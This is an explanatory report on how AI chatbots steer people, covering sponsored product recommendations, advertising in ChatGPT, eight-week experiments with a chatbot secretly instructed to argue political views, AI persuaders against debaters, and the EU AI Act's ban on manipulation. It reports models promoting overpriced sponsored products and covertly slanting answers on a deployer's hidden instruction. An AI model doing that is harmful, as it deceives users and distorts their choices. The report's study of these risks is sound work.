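Models will also promote a clearly overpriced product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, with mild encouragement from the deployer, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper looked for requests that users could make to avoid such recommendations. The most effective request reduced them by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models.

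The user only has to ask for a table. This may work because a table gives every option the same space, so the assistant can't dismiss the cheaper flight in half a sentence. But a user who doesn't suspect anything has no particular reason to ask for one.

### When a platform's knowledge helps its users

In these experiments the researchers decided what the assistant would aim for. A real platform that earns money from sales may do best by finding people what they want, or by exploiting what it knows about them. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023), in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, worked out mathematically when it will do which. Their model has four parts:

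1. A platform offers a shopper one of several products at a time and sets its price. Each product is either good or bad, and the shopper can find out which only by using it.
2. Good products never give trouble. Bad ones eventually do, but some bad products are "glossy", which means that something about them, such as an attractive design or a delayed cost, hides the fault for a while.
3. At first neither side knows which products are glossy. Then the platform collects data on similar customers and learns this.
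4. The shopper doesn't realise that the platform has learned it, and so doesn't treat an offer as a clue.

In this model, only bad products are glossy, so a platform that recognises gloss knows that the product is bad. It can use that knowledge to guide the shopper to something better, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the helpfulness effect, or to sell the glossy product while the fault stays hidden, which they call the manipulation effect.

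Which effect wins depends on how long the gloss lasts. If gloss wears off at rate ρ and a fault then shows itself at rate γ, the average time before the shopper finds out is

1/ρ + 1/γ

Suppose the fault in a bad blender takes a month to appear on average once nothing hides it. If the gloss hides the fault for a week, the shopper finds out after about five weeks, and if it hides the fault for two years, after 25 months. Until then, the shopper sees no trouble and so becomes more confident that the blender is good and willing to pay more for it.

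When gloss fades quickly, a platform can't earn much from glossy products, so its knowledge leaves shoppers better off on average than if it knew nothing. The same knowledge leaves them worse off when gloss lasts. The platform's profits rise in both cases, so higher profits don't show whether shoppers benefit.

When gloss lasts, a wider range of products makes things worse, because the platform is more likely to find one that looks better than it is. If half of all products are bad and half of the bad ones are glossy, a platform with three products has a 58% chance of having at least one glossy product, and a platform with ten has a 94% chance.

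By this reasoning, e-books are among the safer things for a well-informed platform to sell. A reader can usually tell within a few chapters that a novel is dull, but a credit card with a low introductory rate can look like a bargain for months. The e-book experiment may therefore be weak evidence about the products where steering would do the most damage.

In the model, shoppers are harmed because they don't realise what the platform knows. A shopper who did would distrust whatever the platform pushed hardest. Labels and warnings are meant to create that distrust, but in the e-book experiment most people still chose a sponsored book after receiving both.

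### Advertisements below the answer

OpenAI announced plans for advertisements in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for them in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). It began testing them on 9 February with American adults who used the free version of ChatGPT or Go, the cheapest subscription. By the end of August, advertisements were available in more than 40 countries and were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

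OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that advertisements won't change ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says it always labels advertisements and keeps them visually separate from the answers, and that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never see conversations. Users can turn off personalisation, and those on the free version can opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

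OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, explains how the company chooses which advertisements to show. An advertiser writes the advertisement, sets the most it will pay and can describe the conversations in which its product might be relevant. OpenAI's system compares the advertisement and any such description with the current conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, with information from their wider use of ChatGPT. It then holds an auction that accounts for relevance as well as price.

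In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose someone asks for quick dinner recipes. A supermarket bids $4 a click with a relevance score of 0.5, which gives 2.0, and a meal-kit company bids $3 with a score of 0.8, which gives 2.4. The meal-kit company wins despite its lower bid and pays $2.50 a click, because $2.50 × 0.8 equals the supermarket's 2.0. Weighting by relevance makes it harder for a rich advertiser to use high bids to place ads in conversations where nobody wants its product.

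According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a custom language model infers what the user wants over several messages and runs the ad auction. The ads therefore depend on the conversation, though OpenAI promises that they don't influence it.

If OpenAI keeps that promise, the advertisements are most like the version of the e-book experiment in which the chatbot listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. That version had little effect, and ChatGPT's advertisements are less prominent because they come after the answer.

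Early sales figures also suggest that the advertisements are fairly weak. A shop earns $0.89 from a visit through a ChatGPT advertisement, compared with $2.45 from a visit through a Google search advertisement (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). A ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give shops the same return as Google, but one advertiser paid $1.72. These figures don't measure how persuasive the advertisements are, since some visitors would have bought the product anyway and others may have been a long way from deciding. OpenAI mentions an online shop that earned three times what it spent, but OpenAI chose that example itself.

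Being named in the answer may be worth much more. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) linked people's chatbot conversations to their later searches and browsing, with their consent, and reports that assistants can move people towards brands they had shown no interest in. If an unpaid mention can attract new customers, advertisers would presumably pay well for one, so OpenAI is turning down money as long as it keeps answers and advertisements separate.

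### Health, finance and sponsored agents

OpenAI has already relaxed some of its other limits. At launch, it kept advertisements away from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance advertisements and had changed its rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). Permission to advertise a health product doesn't necessarily extend to conversations about someone's illness, and OpenAI says it still tries to keep advertisements out of sensitive contexts. But faults in health and finance products can take a long time to show. A person may take a useless supplement for years, or learn what a loan costs only when the rate goes up.

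In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, chatbots that represent an advertiser. Someone who clicks on an advertisement can start a labelled conversation with the business's agent and follow a link to the business's website. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that OpenAI describes this conversation as separate from ChatGPT's independent answers and from the user's original conversation. OpenAI began testing the agents with selected advertisers in the United States.

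A sponsored agent openly tries to persuade people during the conversation. The closest comparison is the labelled chatbot in the e-book experiment, where 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book. There are two reasons to expect people to be more careful with a sponsored agent than the readers in that experiment were with the chatbot. They have chosen to talk to a seller, whereas the readers were using what looked like a general guide to the catalogue. They can also go back to ChatGPT and ask whether the agent's claims are true.

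But both kinds of conversation take place in ChatGPT, so people may carry over their trust in its ordinary answers. OpenAI could test this by checking whether users remember, an hour later, which kind of conversation a product recommendation came from. OpenAI also plans to look for "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, and the more advertisements resemble ordinary answers, the harder it will be for users to tell them apart.

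### Who sees the advertisements

Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, working with Ro Encarnación, studied who sees advertisements in ChatGPT by using 91 simulated accounts that represented people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. They discuss the study in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Brookings Institution, 2026). The accounts received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations, about one advertisement for every 35 conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

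Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more advertisements. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so an account from a neighbourhood $20,000 richer had odds about a third lower. Race made no detectable difference, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

The analysis can't explain the pattern, and it doesn't show that OpenAI intended it. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated people may have talked about different things. People with less money are also less likely to pay for an ad-free subscription, which may further increase the advertising they see. If advertisers could ever pay to influence the answers on the free version, the same people would bear most of the harm.

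The researchers found the advertisements clearly separated from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised. Most promoted a company instead of a particular product, which makes them less like advice than a recommendation for a specific pair of headphones would be.

### What rival companies promise

Anthropic has made the broadest promise, covering both advertisements beside the answer and persuasion inside it. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the company says that Claude will stay free of advertisements, that advertisers won't influence its answers and that it won't include unrequested paid placements for other companies' products. Anthropic promoted the pledge in a campaign before the Super Bowl with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*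 (2026).

Google made a much weaker commitment, saying only that it had no current plans for ads in Gemini, and it already sells ads in its AI-written search results. Microsoft had ads in its Copilot chatbot before OpenAI introduced them in ChatGPT.

Companies can reverse their positions on advertising. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once called it a "last resort", as Salvi and colleagues point out. Still, a public pledge makes a reversal more embarrassing, and a company that uses its pledge to sell subscriptions would risk losing customers by breaking it.

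GPT-5.2's mentions of Vanguard in its financial advice suggest that a chatbot can favour some companies even without advertisements. This bias may come from the model's training data. It can still cost users money if the recommended product is a poor choice, but no sponsor is paying the deployer to maintain it.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can see whether an advertisement is labeled and where it appears. Researchers can count who receives advertisements, as Friedler and colleagues did. It is much harder to check whether a sponsor has influenced the ChatGPT answer above the advertisement.

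*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that labels mean little because users can't tell, without access to OpenAI's training data and methods, whether it has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product. That is true of a single user, who has only one answer to look at, but researchers with many test accounts could compare answers and would have a better chance of detecting such changes.

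Researchers could, for example, create free accounts, opt a random half of them out of advertisements, and ask all of them the same questions. If ChatGPT named an advertiser's brand more often in the accounts with advertisements, its answers would probably not be independent of the advertising. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 20% of answers naming the brand to 25%, researchers would need about 1,100 answers from each group, far fewer than the 127,000 conversations in the study of who sees advertisements.

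This test would miss steering that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone, because both groups would receive it. Comparing answers before and after a brand started advertising might catch that. But a brand that spends more on advertising may also be getting more popular, and the assistant might then mention it more even without steering. Counting names would also miss an assistant that mentions every brand equally often but describes each of the sponsor's rivals in one flat sentence. Researchers would have to compare the descriptions too, as Salvi and colleagues did.

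Users may be even less likely to notice advertising in a product they already know. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that wove advertisements into its answers, and many participants detected them because the chatbot behaved differently from the ChatGPT they were used to. If ChatGPT itself changed gradually, users would have no familiar version to compare it with. Far more participants asked the chatbot about the advertisements, or told it to stop showing them, than clicked on the link that disclosed them. An assistant that had to answer truthfully any question about whether a sponsor had influenced its advice might therefore inform more people than a label does, provided they thought to ask.

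Salvi and colleagues suggest that independent auditors should examine the hidden instructions that deployers give their assistants. Auditors could easily spot an instruction to favour a sponsor this way, but not a preference that came from training.

Regulators can demand records that researchers can't get. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered companies that offer AI companions to report on their advertising, safety and handling of data. Those orders came before ChatGPT had advertisements, and a company that receives one isn't being accused of breaking the law. A similar order about ChatGPT's answers could cover training goals and internal messages, the kind of records in which prosecutors found the evidence against Practice Fusion.

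## Chatbots that argue a political view without saying so

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. Users notice something that blatant, but a company could make its political persuasion harder to notice by having its chatbot wait for a suitable moment and make its case in passing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built such a chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. It barely changed people's views, although a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot changed them a great deal.

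### Eight weeks with a hidden aim

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled to use a new general-purpose chatbot. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, for users who preferred it, Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- 1,422 people used the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.
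- 1,106 people used the chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used it without the instruction, but ended the eight weeks with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of basic income.

The hidden instruction told the model to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted, such as in a discussion of jobs, taxes or automation. The model was then to add a sentence or two arguing for its assigned side, which was the opposite of the user's own view.

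Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading people. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money. AI companies also plausibly have an interest in it, since a non-profit chaired by Sam Altman has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued for | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
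|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Plausible range for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The effect of hidden persuasion is about as large as the effect of a campaign advertisement on how much people like a candidate. It is only just distinguishable from chance, and weekly surveys during the study detected no effect.

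The open conversation had an advantage in timing, because people answered the questions immediately after it. Those whose chatbot had the hidden instruction might have last read an argument about basic income weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden instruction had so little effect. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted.

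### Rare arguments or weak ones

Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the conversations in the group with the hidden instruction. After five weeks, two-thirds of that group had never seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group finished the experiment without seeing the chatbot mention basic income.

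The chatbot would have had fewer chances to argue a view on other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, while immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

When the chatbot did mention basic income, it often hedged, especially when it was supposed to argue against it. Only about half of the mentions clearly took the assigned side. The instruction raised the share of people who read at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, the average effect on the people it reached was

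0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Even among people who read the arguments, the effect is only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The fact that some people didn't read them therefore explains only a factor of two in the tenfold difference.

Those people didn't read much. They averaged fewer than three such conversations in eight weeks, and a typical mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third read more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but their views shifted no more. There is therefore no sign that more mentions would have helped, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

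The effect of the arguments may also have worn off quickly. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the day before the final survey, the effect on those it reached was about 0.14 standard deviations. Among everyone who had given it an opening in the week before the survey, the effect was 0.09. People chose when to talk about money, so this pattern is only suggestive.

An earlier test on the same platform shows that a chatbot can persuade people without revealing its aim, but that it needs their attention on the subject for more than a sentence or two. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed either to stress social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 after three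 weeks and had almost disappeared after nine.

Some users noticed the hidden persuasion about basic income. They rated the chatbot slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as other users and sent about as many messages. A company might hardly notice such small differences, but it would also have gained almost nothing from the persuasion. If it had the chatbot argue harder, more users would probably notice.

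### AI against debaters and canvassers

Despite the weak result, AI can be good at arguing about politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that leading models persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

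The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
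|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth of online workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then used about 50% more checkable claims, but their one-point improvement could be due to chance. No individual persuader was reliably better than the AI.

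In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The result shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think. However, people may be more willing to give away a pound they have just received than their own savings, and canvassers normally work face to face, not by text.

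### More information, faster

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Participants' ratings fit this explanation. The limit lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points out of 100, but enjoyment and the feeling of being understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects or prove that the claims themselves persuaded people.

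If AI's advantage comes from how much it can say, a chatbot loses most of that advantage when it hides its persuasion. A chatbot that has to slip one or two sentences into a conversation about household bills is limited in much the same way as the slowed-down AI, and it has only one turn.

People may also resist an AI less than a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to another person and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

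In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, by contrast, it made no difference whether people thought a reply came from an AI. But those participants read a single reply and couldn't argue back, so the results are compatible with Tomaino's explanation. The tendency to argue less with an AI may also have helped the AI against the debaters, since anyone who received 300 words in under a second could guess that an AI had written them. Slowing the AI down made it seem more human, so people may have argued back more, which would be a second reason it lost its lead.

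Most of the attitude change faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, researchers detected no effect on a new donation after four and a half months. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded by the same proportion as the AI's effect in Hackenburg's study, it would shrink from 0.36 standard deviations to about 0.05, not far above the effect of hidden persuasion. This comparison is rough because the issues and countries differ, but it suggests that the gap between open and hidden persuasion is widest just after the conversation.

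### Larger models and persuasive training

AI has become more persuasive as models have grown, but not dramatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI, cites an estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points each time the computing power used to train a model increases tenfold. If that trend held, a model trained with 100 times as much computing power would move people only 3.6 points further. By comparison, slowing the AI down and shortening its replies reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

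Model size seems to matter even less when the model writes a single message. Bocconi University describes an experiment in which nearly 26,000 Americans read short political messages written by 24 models. The messages shifted their views by 5.77 points on average, and larger models were only slightly more persuasive than smaller ones.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a study of 19 models and more than 42,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade mattered more than its size, as did telling it to fill its replies with facts. The safety report notes that developers can make a model more persuasive by using feedback on whether users were convinced. Personalisation increased persuasion by about three points in some studies and by little or nothing in others.

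*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models released in 2025 persuaded people more than real campaign advertisements did, whereas older models had been about as persuasive as the advertisements. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model and Grok the least.

Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot a hidden instruction but no special training. A developer could train a model to make its passing remarks more convincing, which their experiment didn't test. But even a more persuasive model would have few chances to influence people on a subject that comes up in 3.4% of conversations.

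### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). He hoped the chatbots would make more people feel the campaign had listened to them. A person usually writes the opening text, and the chatbot takes over if the voter answers.

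Few voters reply to political chatbots. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one midterm campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Before the April 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had a chatbot text 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. These figures come from the group and were reported in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

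A partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, gave a higher rate in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). He said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000–30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts. Both claims can be true if each voter received several texts.

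If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had a conversation as effective as the open one about basic income, and it changed votes as readily as opinions, the chatbot would have won Taylor about 2,100 votes, or one for every 500 people it texted. If it affected only the 10–20% who kept texting, it would have won her 200–400 votes. Taylor won by a wide margin, so the chatbot almost certainly didn't decide the election.

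The sceptics' main argument is that people outside experiments may not pay attention. Simon and Tadepalli both accept that AI persuades people in experiments, but point out that researchers pay participants for their attention. A campaign has to win it from people who are busy, uninterested or annoyed. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (Nyhan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) likewise predicts that most people will keep following little political news, however much they use AI.

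Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the midterm results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, which cost at least $187 million, so if the advertising had worked, Republicans might have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than the reply rates, because polls miss for many reasons and a four-point error could easily hide a half-point effect. Most of the money also went on advertisements, which can't answer a voter's objections the way a chatbot can.

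AI texting may still be worthwhile for campaigns, because the alternatives are weak too. Ordinary political texts raise turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares what chatbots and traditional methods cost per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters' attention. Simon gives its estimates as $48–75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. That is a useful saving for a campaign but not a drastic one, even though chatbots can hold thousands of conversations at once.

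### Small shifts and voters who ask

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to text anyone, because its users come to it. Suppose half of a country's voters use the same chatbot, and it shifts one in a hundred of those users from one candidate to the other. The first candidate loses 0.5% of all votes and the second gains them, so the gap between the two changes by one percentage point, which would be enough to decide a very close election.

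Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close race. But the true effect behind their one-point estimate could easily be zero, and they expect opinions to shift less in a prominent election, where people hold firmer views than on basic income. The company would also have to keep the instruction secret while its chatbot repeated the same arguments to millions of people, any of whom could publish the replies.

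The attention problem disappears when users raise the election themselves. In late September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. About 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation, which would be some 25 of the 250,000 conversations in the sample. Even so, chatbots hold a very large number of conversations, and a person needs to ask only once before voting.

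Other estimates suggest a substantial audience, though they come from organisations that sell or promote campaign services. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions a week. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief* (2026) cites a poll in which 15% of voters said they planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. It also mentions a voter in Baltimore who cut his ballot research from about 20 hours to one.

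People who ask a chatbot about politics won't necessarily do what it suggests. Velez and colleagues expect them to be more politically engaged than average, and such people tend to be the hardest to persuade. Macdonald (2026) describes experiments in which nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation used a chatbot that discussed their policy priorities. They learned a lot but were no more likely to affiliate with a party. That chatbot was meant to inform them, though, so the result doesn't show how they would have responded to one that secretly promoted a candidate.

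The Baltimore voter may be easier to influence than either group. Someone can care a lot about politics and still know nothing about the candidates for a local office. A voter who uses a chatbot instead of reading for 19 hours also misses most of the information that could have shown that an answer was slanted.

### Why a chatbot can sell a book more easily than a policy

In the e-book experiment, a persuading chatbot raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by about 41 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion raised support for the chatbot's side by about one. These results don't contradict each other. A chatbot's average effect on its users is

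share of users it reaches × effect on each user it reaches

The e-book chatbot reached every participant, because they had all come for a book and had to choose one before leaving. The political chatbot's users had usually come for something else, and it presented a clear argument to only about half of them.

The effect on each person was also bound to be larger for books. Few readers had an opinion about the sponsored titles, whereas the political chatbot argued against people's existing views unless they were neutral. The e-book chatbot could control which books readers saw and how it described the sponsored titles' rivals, and readers chose within minutes. The political chatbot had only a sentence or two to make its case, and the survey might come weeks later.

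When the conversation is about the decision itself, the results are much closer. The open conversation about basic income shifted support by 21 points, and the e-book chatbot with a hidden aim raised sponsored choices by the same amount. Both are large effects for a single conversation, but the match is a coincidence, since one measures opinion and the other purchases.

A voter who asks a chatbot whom to choose for county judge is much like the book buyer. The voter has no firm view, the chatbot selects and describes the options, and the voter may fill out the ballot minutes later. A deployer that wanted to influence elections would probably achieve more by slanting its answers to such questions than by inserting political arguments into conversations about household bills.

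## The European ban on manipulative AI and developers' own limits

The European Union has banned some forms of manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers a chatbot that tricks people into taking a dangerous medicine. It probably doesn't cover one that secretly steers readers towards a sponsor's novel, and lawyers could argue either way about one that slants its answers about an election. AI developers have also set limits for themselves, most of them voluntary.

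### What Article 5 prohibits

The ban is part of Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how it interprets them in *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published the same month. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that these guidelines aren't binding.

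A company breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. It puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made.
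4. The result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition applies to both the company that develops a system and the company that deploys it. A shop that builds an assistant on somebody else's model must not use it for prohibited manipulation or bypass its safeguards. The model's developer must take reasonable steps to prevent such uses if it can foresee them, and the European Commission expects the developer to forbid them in its terms of use.

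According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the second condition in the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, and the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. Without that change, the ban would have missed most of what chatbots do, because they persuade people with sentences that anyone can read. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or weaknesses, and they can count even if people notice the influence but can't resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

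The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn it better ratings in training. So a chatbot that learned to flatter its users could in principle meet the second condition. But a chatbot that states something false by mistake may fall outside the ban if its developer has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

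The third condition is that the system substantially influences behaviour, but an authority doesn't have to wait until people have acted. It can rely on evidence that the system is capable of distorting their decisions. The authority would normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but it can consider particular individuals instead if the system tailors its manipulation to each user.

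A randomised experiment could supply some of this evidence, but a large persuasive effect wouldn't be enough, because a chatbot that uses accurate facts to talk people out of a conspiracy theory also changes what they do, and leaves them better informed. The authority would have to show that the system made people's decisions less informed, for instance by comparing how it describes sponsored and unsponsored products.

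Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The European Commission's factors for judging whether harm is significant include its severity, duration and reversibility, the number of people affected and their vulnerability. The Commission also says that the effect on each individual must be significant. If a shopping assistant costs each of ten million users €3 a year, they lose €30 million in total, but it is hard to identify one user who has suffered significant harm.

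### Vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability that comes from someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It again requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it has no condition about techniques, so an openly labelled sales pitch could break it. The law firm Wiggin cites the guidelines' example of an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with predatory financial products.

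This doesn't make it illegal to show more advertisements to poorer people, as ChatGPT appeared to do in the study with simulated accounts. The advertisements would also have to distort people's behaviour and be likely to cause serious harm. The list also leaves out inexperience, which seems to have made some doctors more susceptible to Practice Fusion's alert.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These are the highest fines in the Act, and the European Commission gives that as a reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

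National authorities enforce them. Member states had to designate those authorities by 2 August 2025, when the Act's rules on penalties also began to apply. An authority can open a case itself or respond to a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. But the e-book experiment showed that most people don't notice when a chatbot is steering them, so complaints are an unreliable way to detect manipulation.

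### Persuasion and advertising that remain legal

The bans don't apply to what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. The Commission describes a system that appeals to reason and emotions "but explains the AI System's objectives and functioning" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the example of personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms.

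Personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself either. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, it becomes a problem when it uses techniques that undermine people's autonomy or exploit their vulnerabilities, and complying with EU data-protection law should reduce that risk. On this reading, labelled advertisements below a chatbot's answer would normally be lawful.

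The European Commission relies heavily on transparency, but the evidence that it protects people is weak. In the e-book experiment, most people still chose a sponsored book after seeing a warning and labels. The Commission accepts that a deceptive technique can still distort people's behaviour after they have seen a notice. But a company that discloses its aim has a much better defence than one that hides it, even if it sells nearly as many books.

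### A book, a medicine and an election

The table applies the conditions to three chatbots, each with a secret instruction from its deployer. The judgements are interpretations of the guidelines, not court rulings.

| Condition | Promotes a cheap book | Promotes a harmful medicine | Argues for a political candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company uses an AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably | Probably | Probably |
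| Material distortion of an informed decision | Probably | Probably | Depends on the conversation |
| Significant harm | No | Yes | Doubtful |

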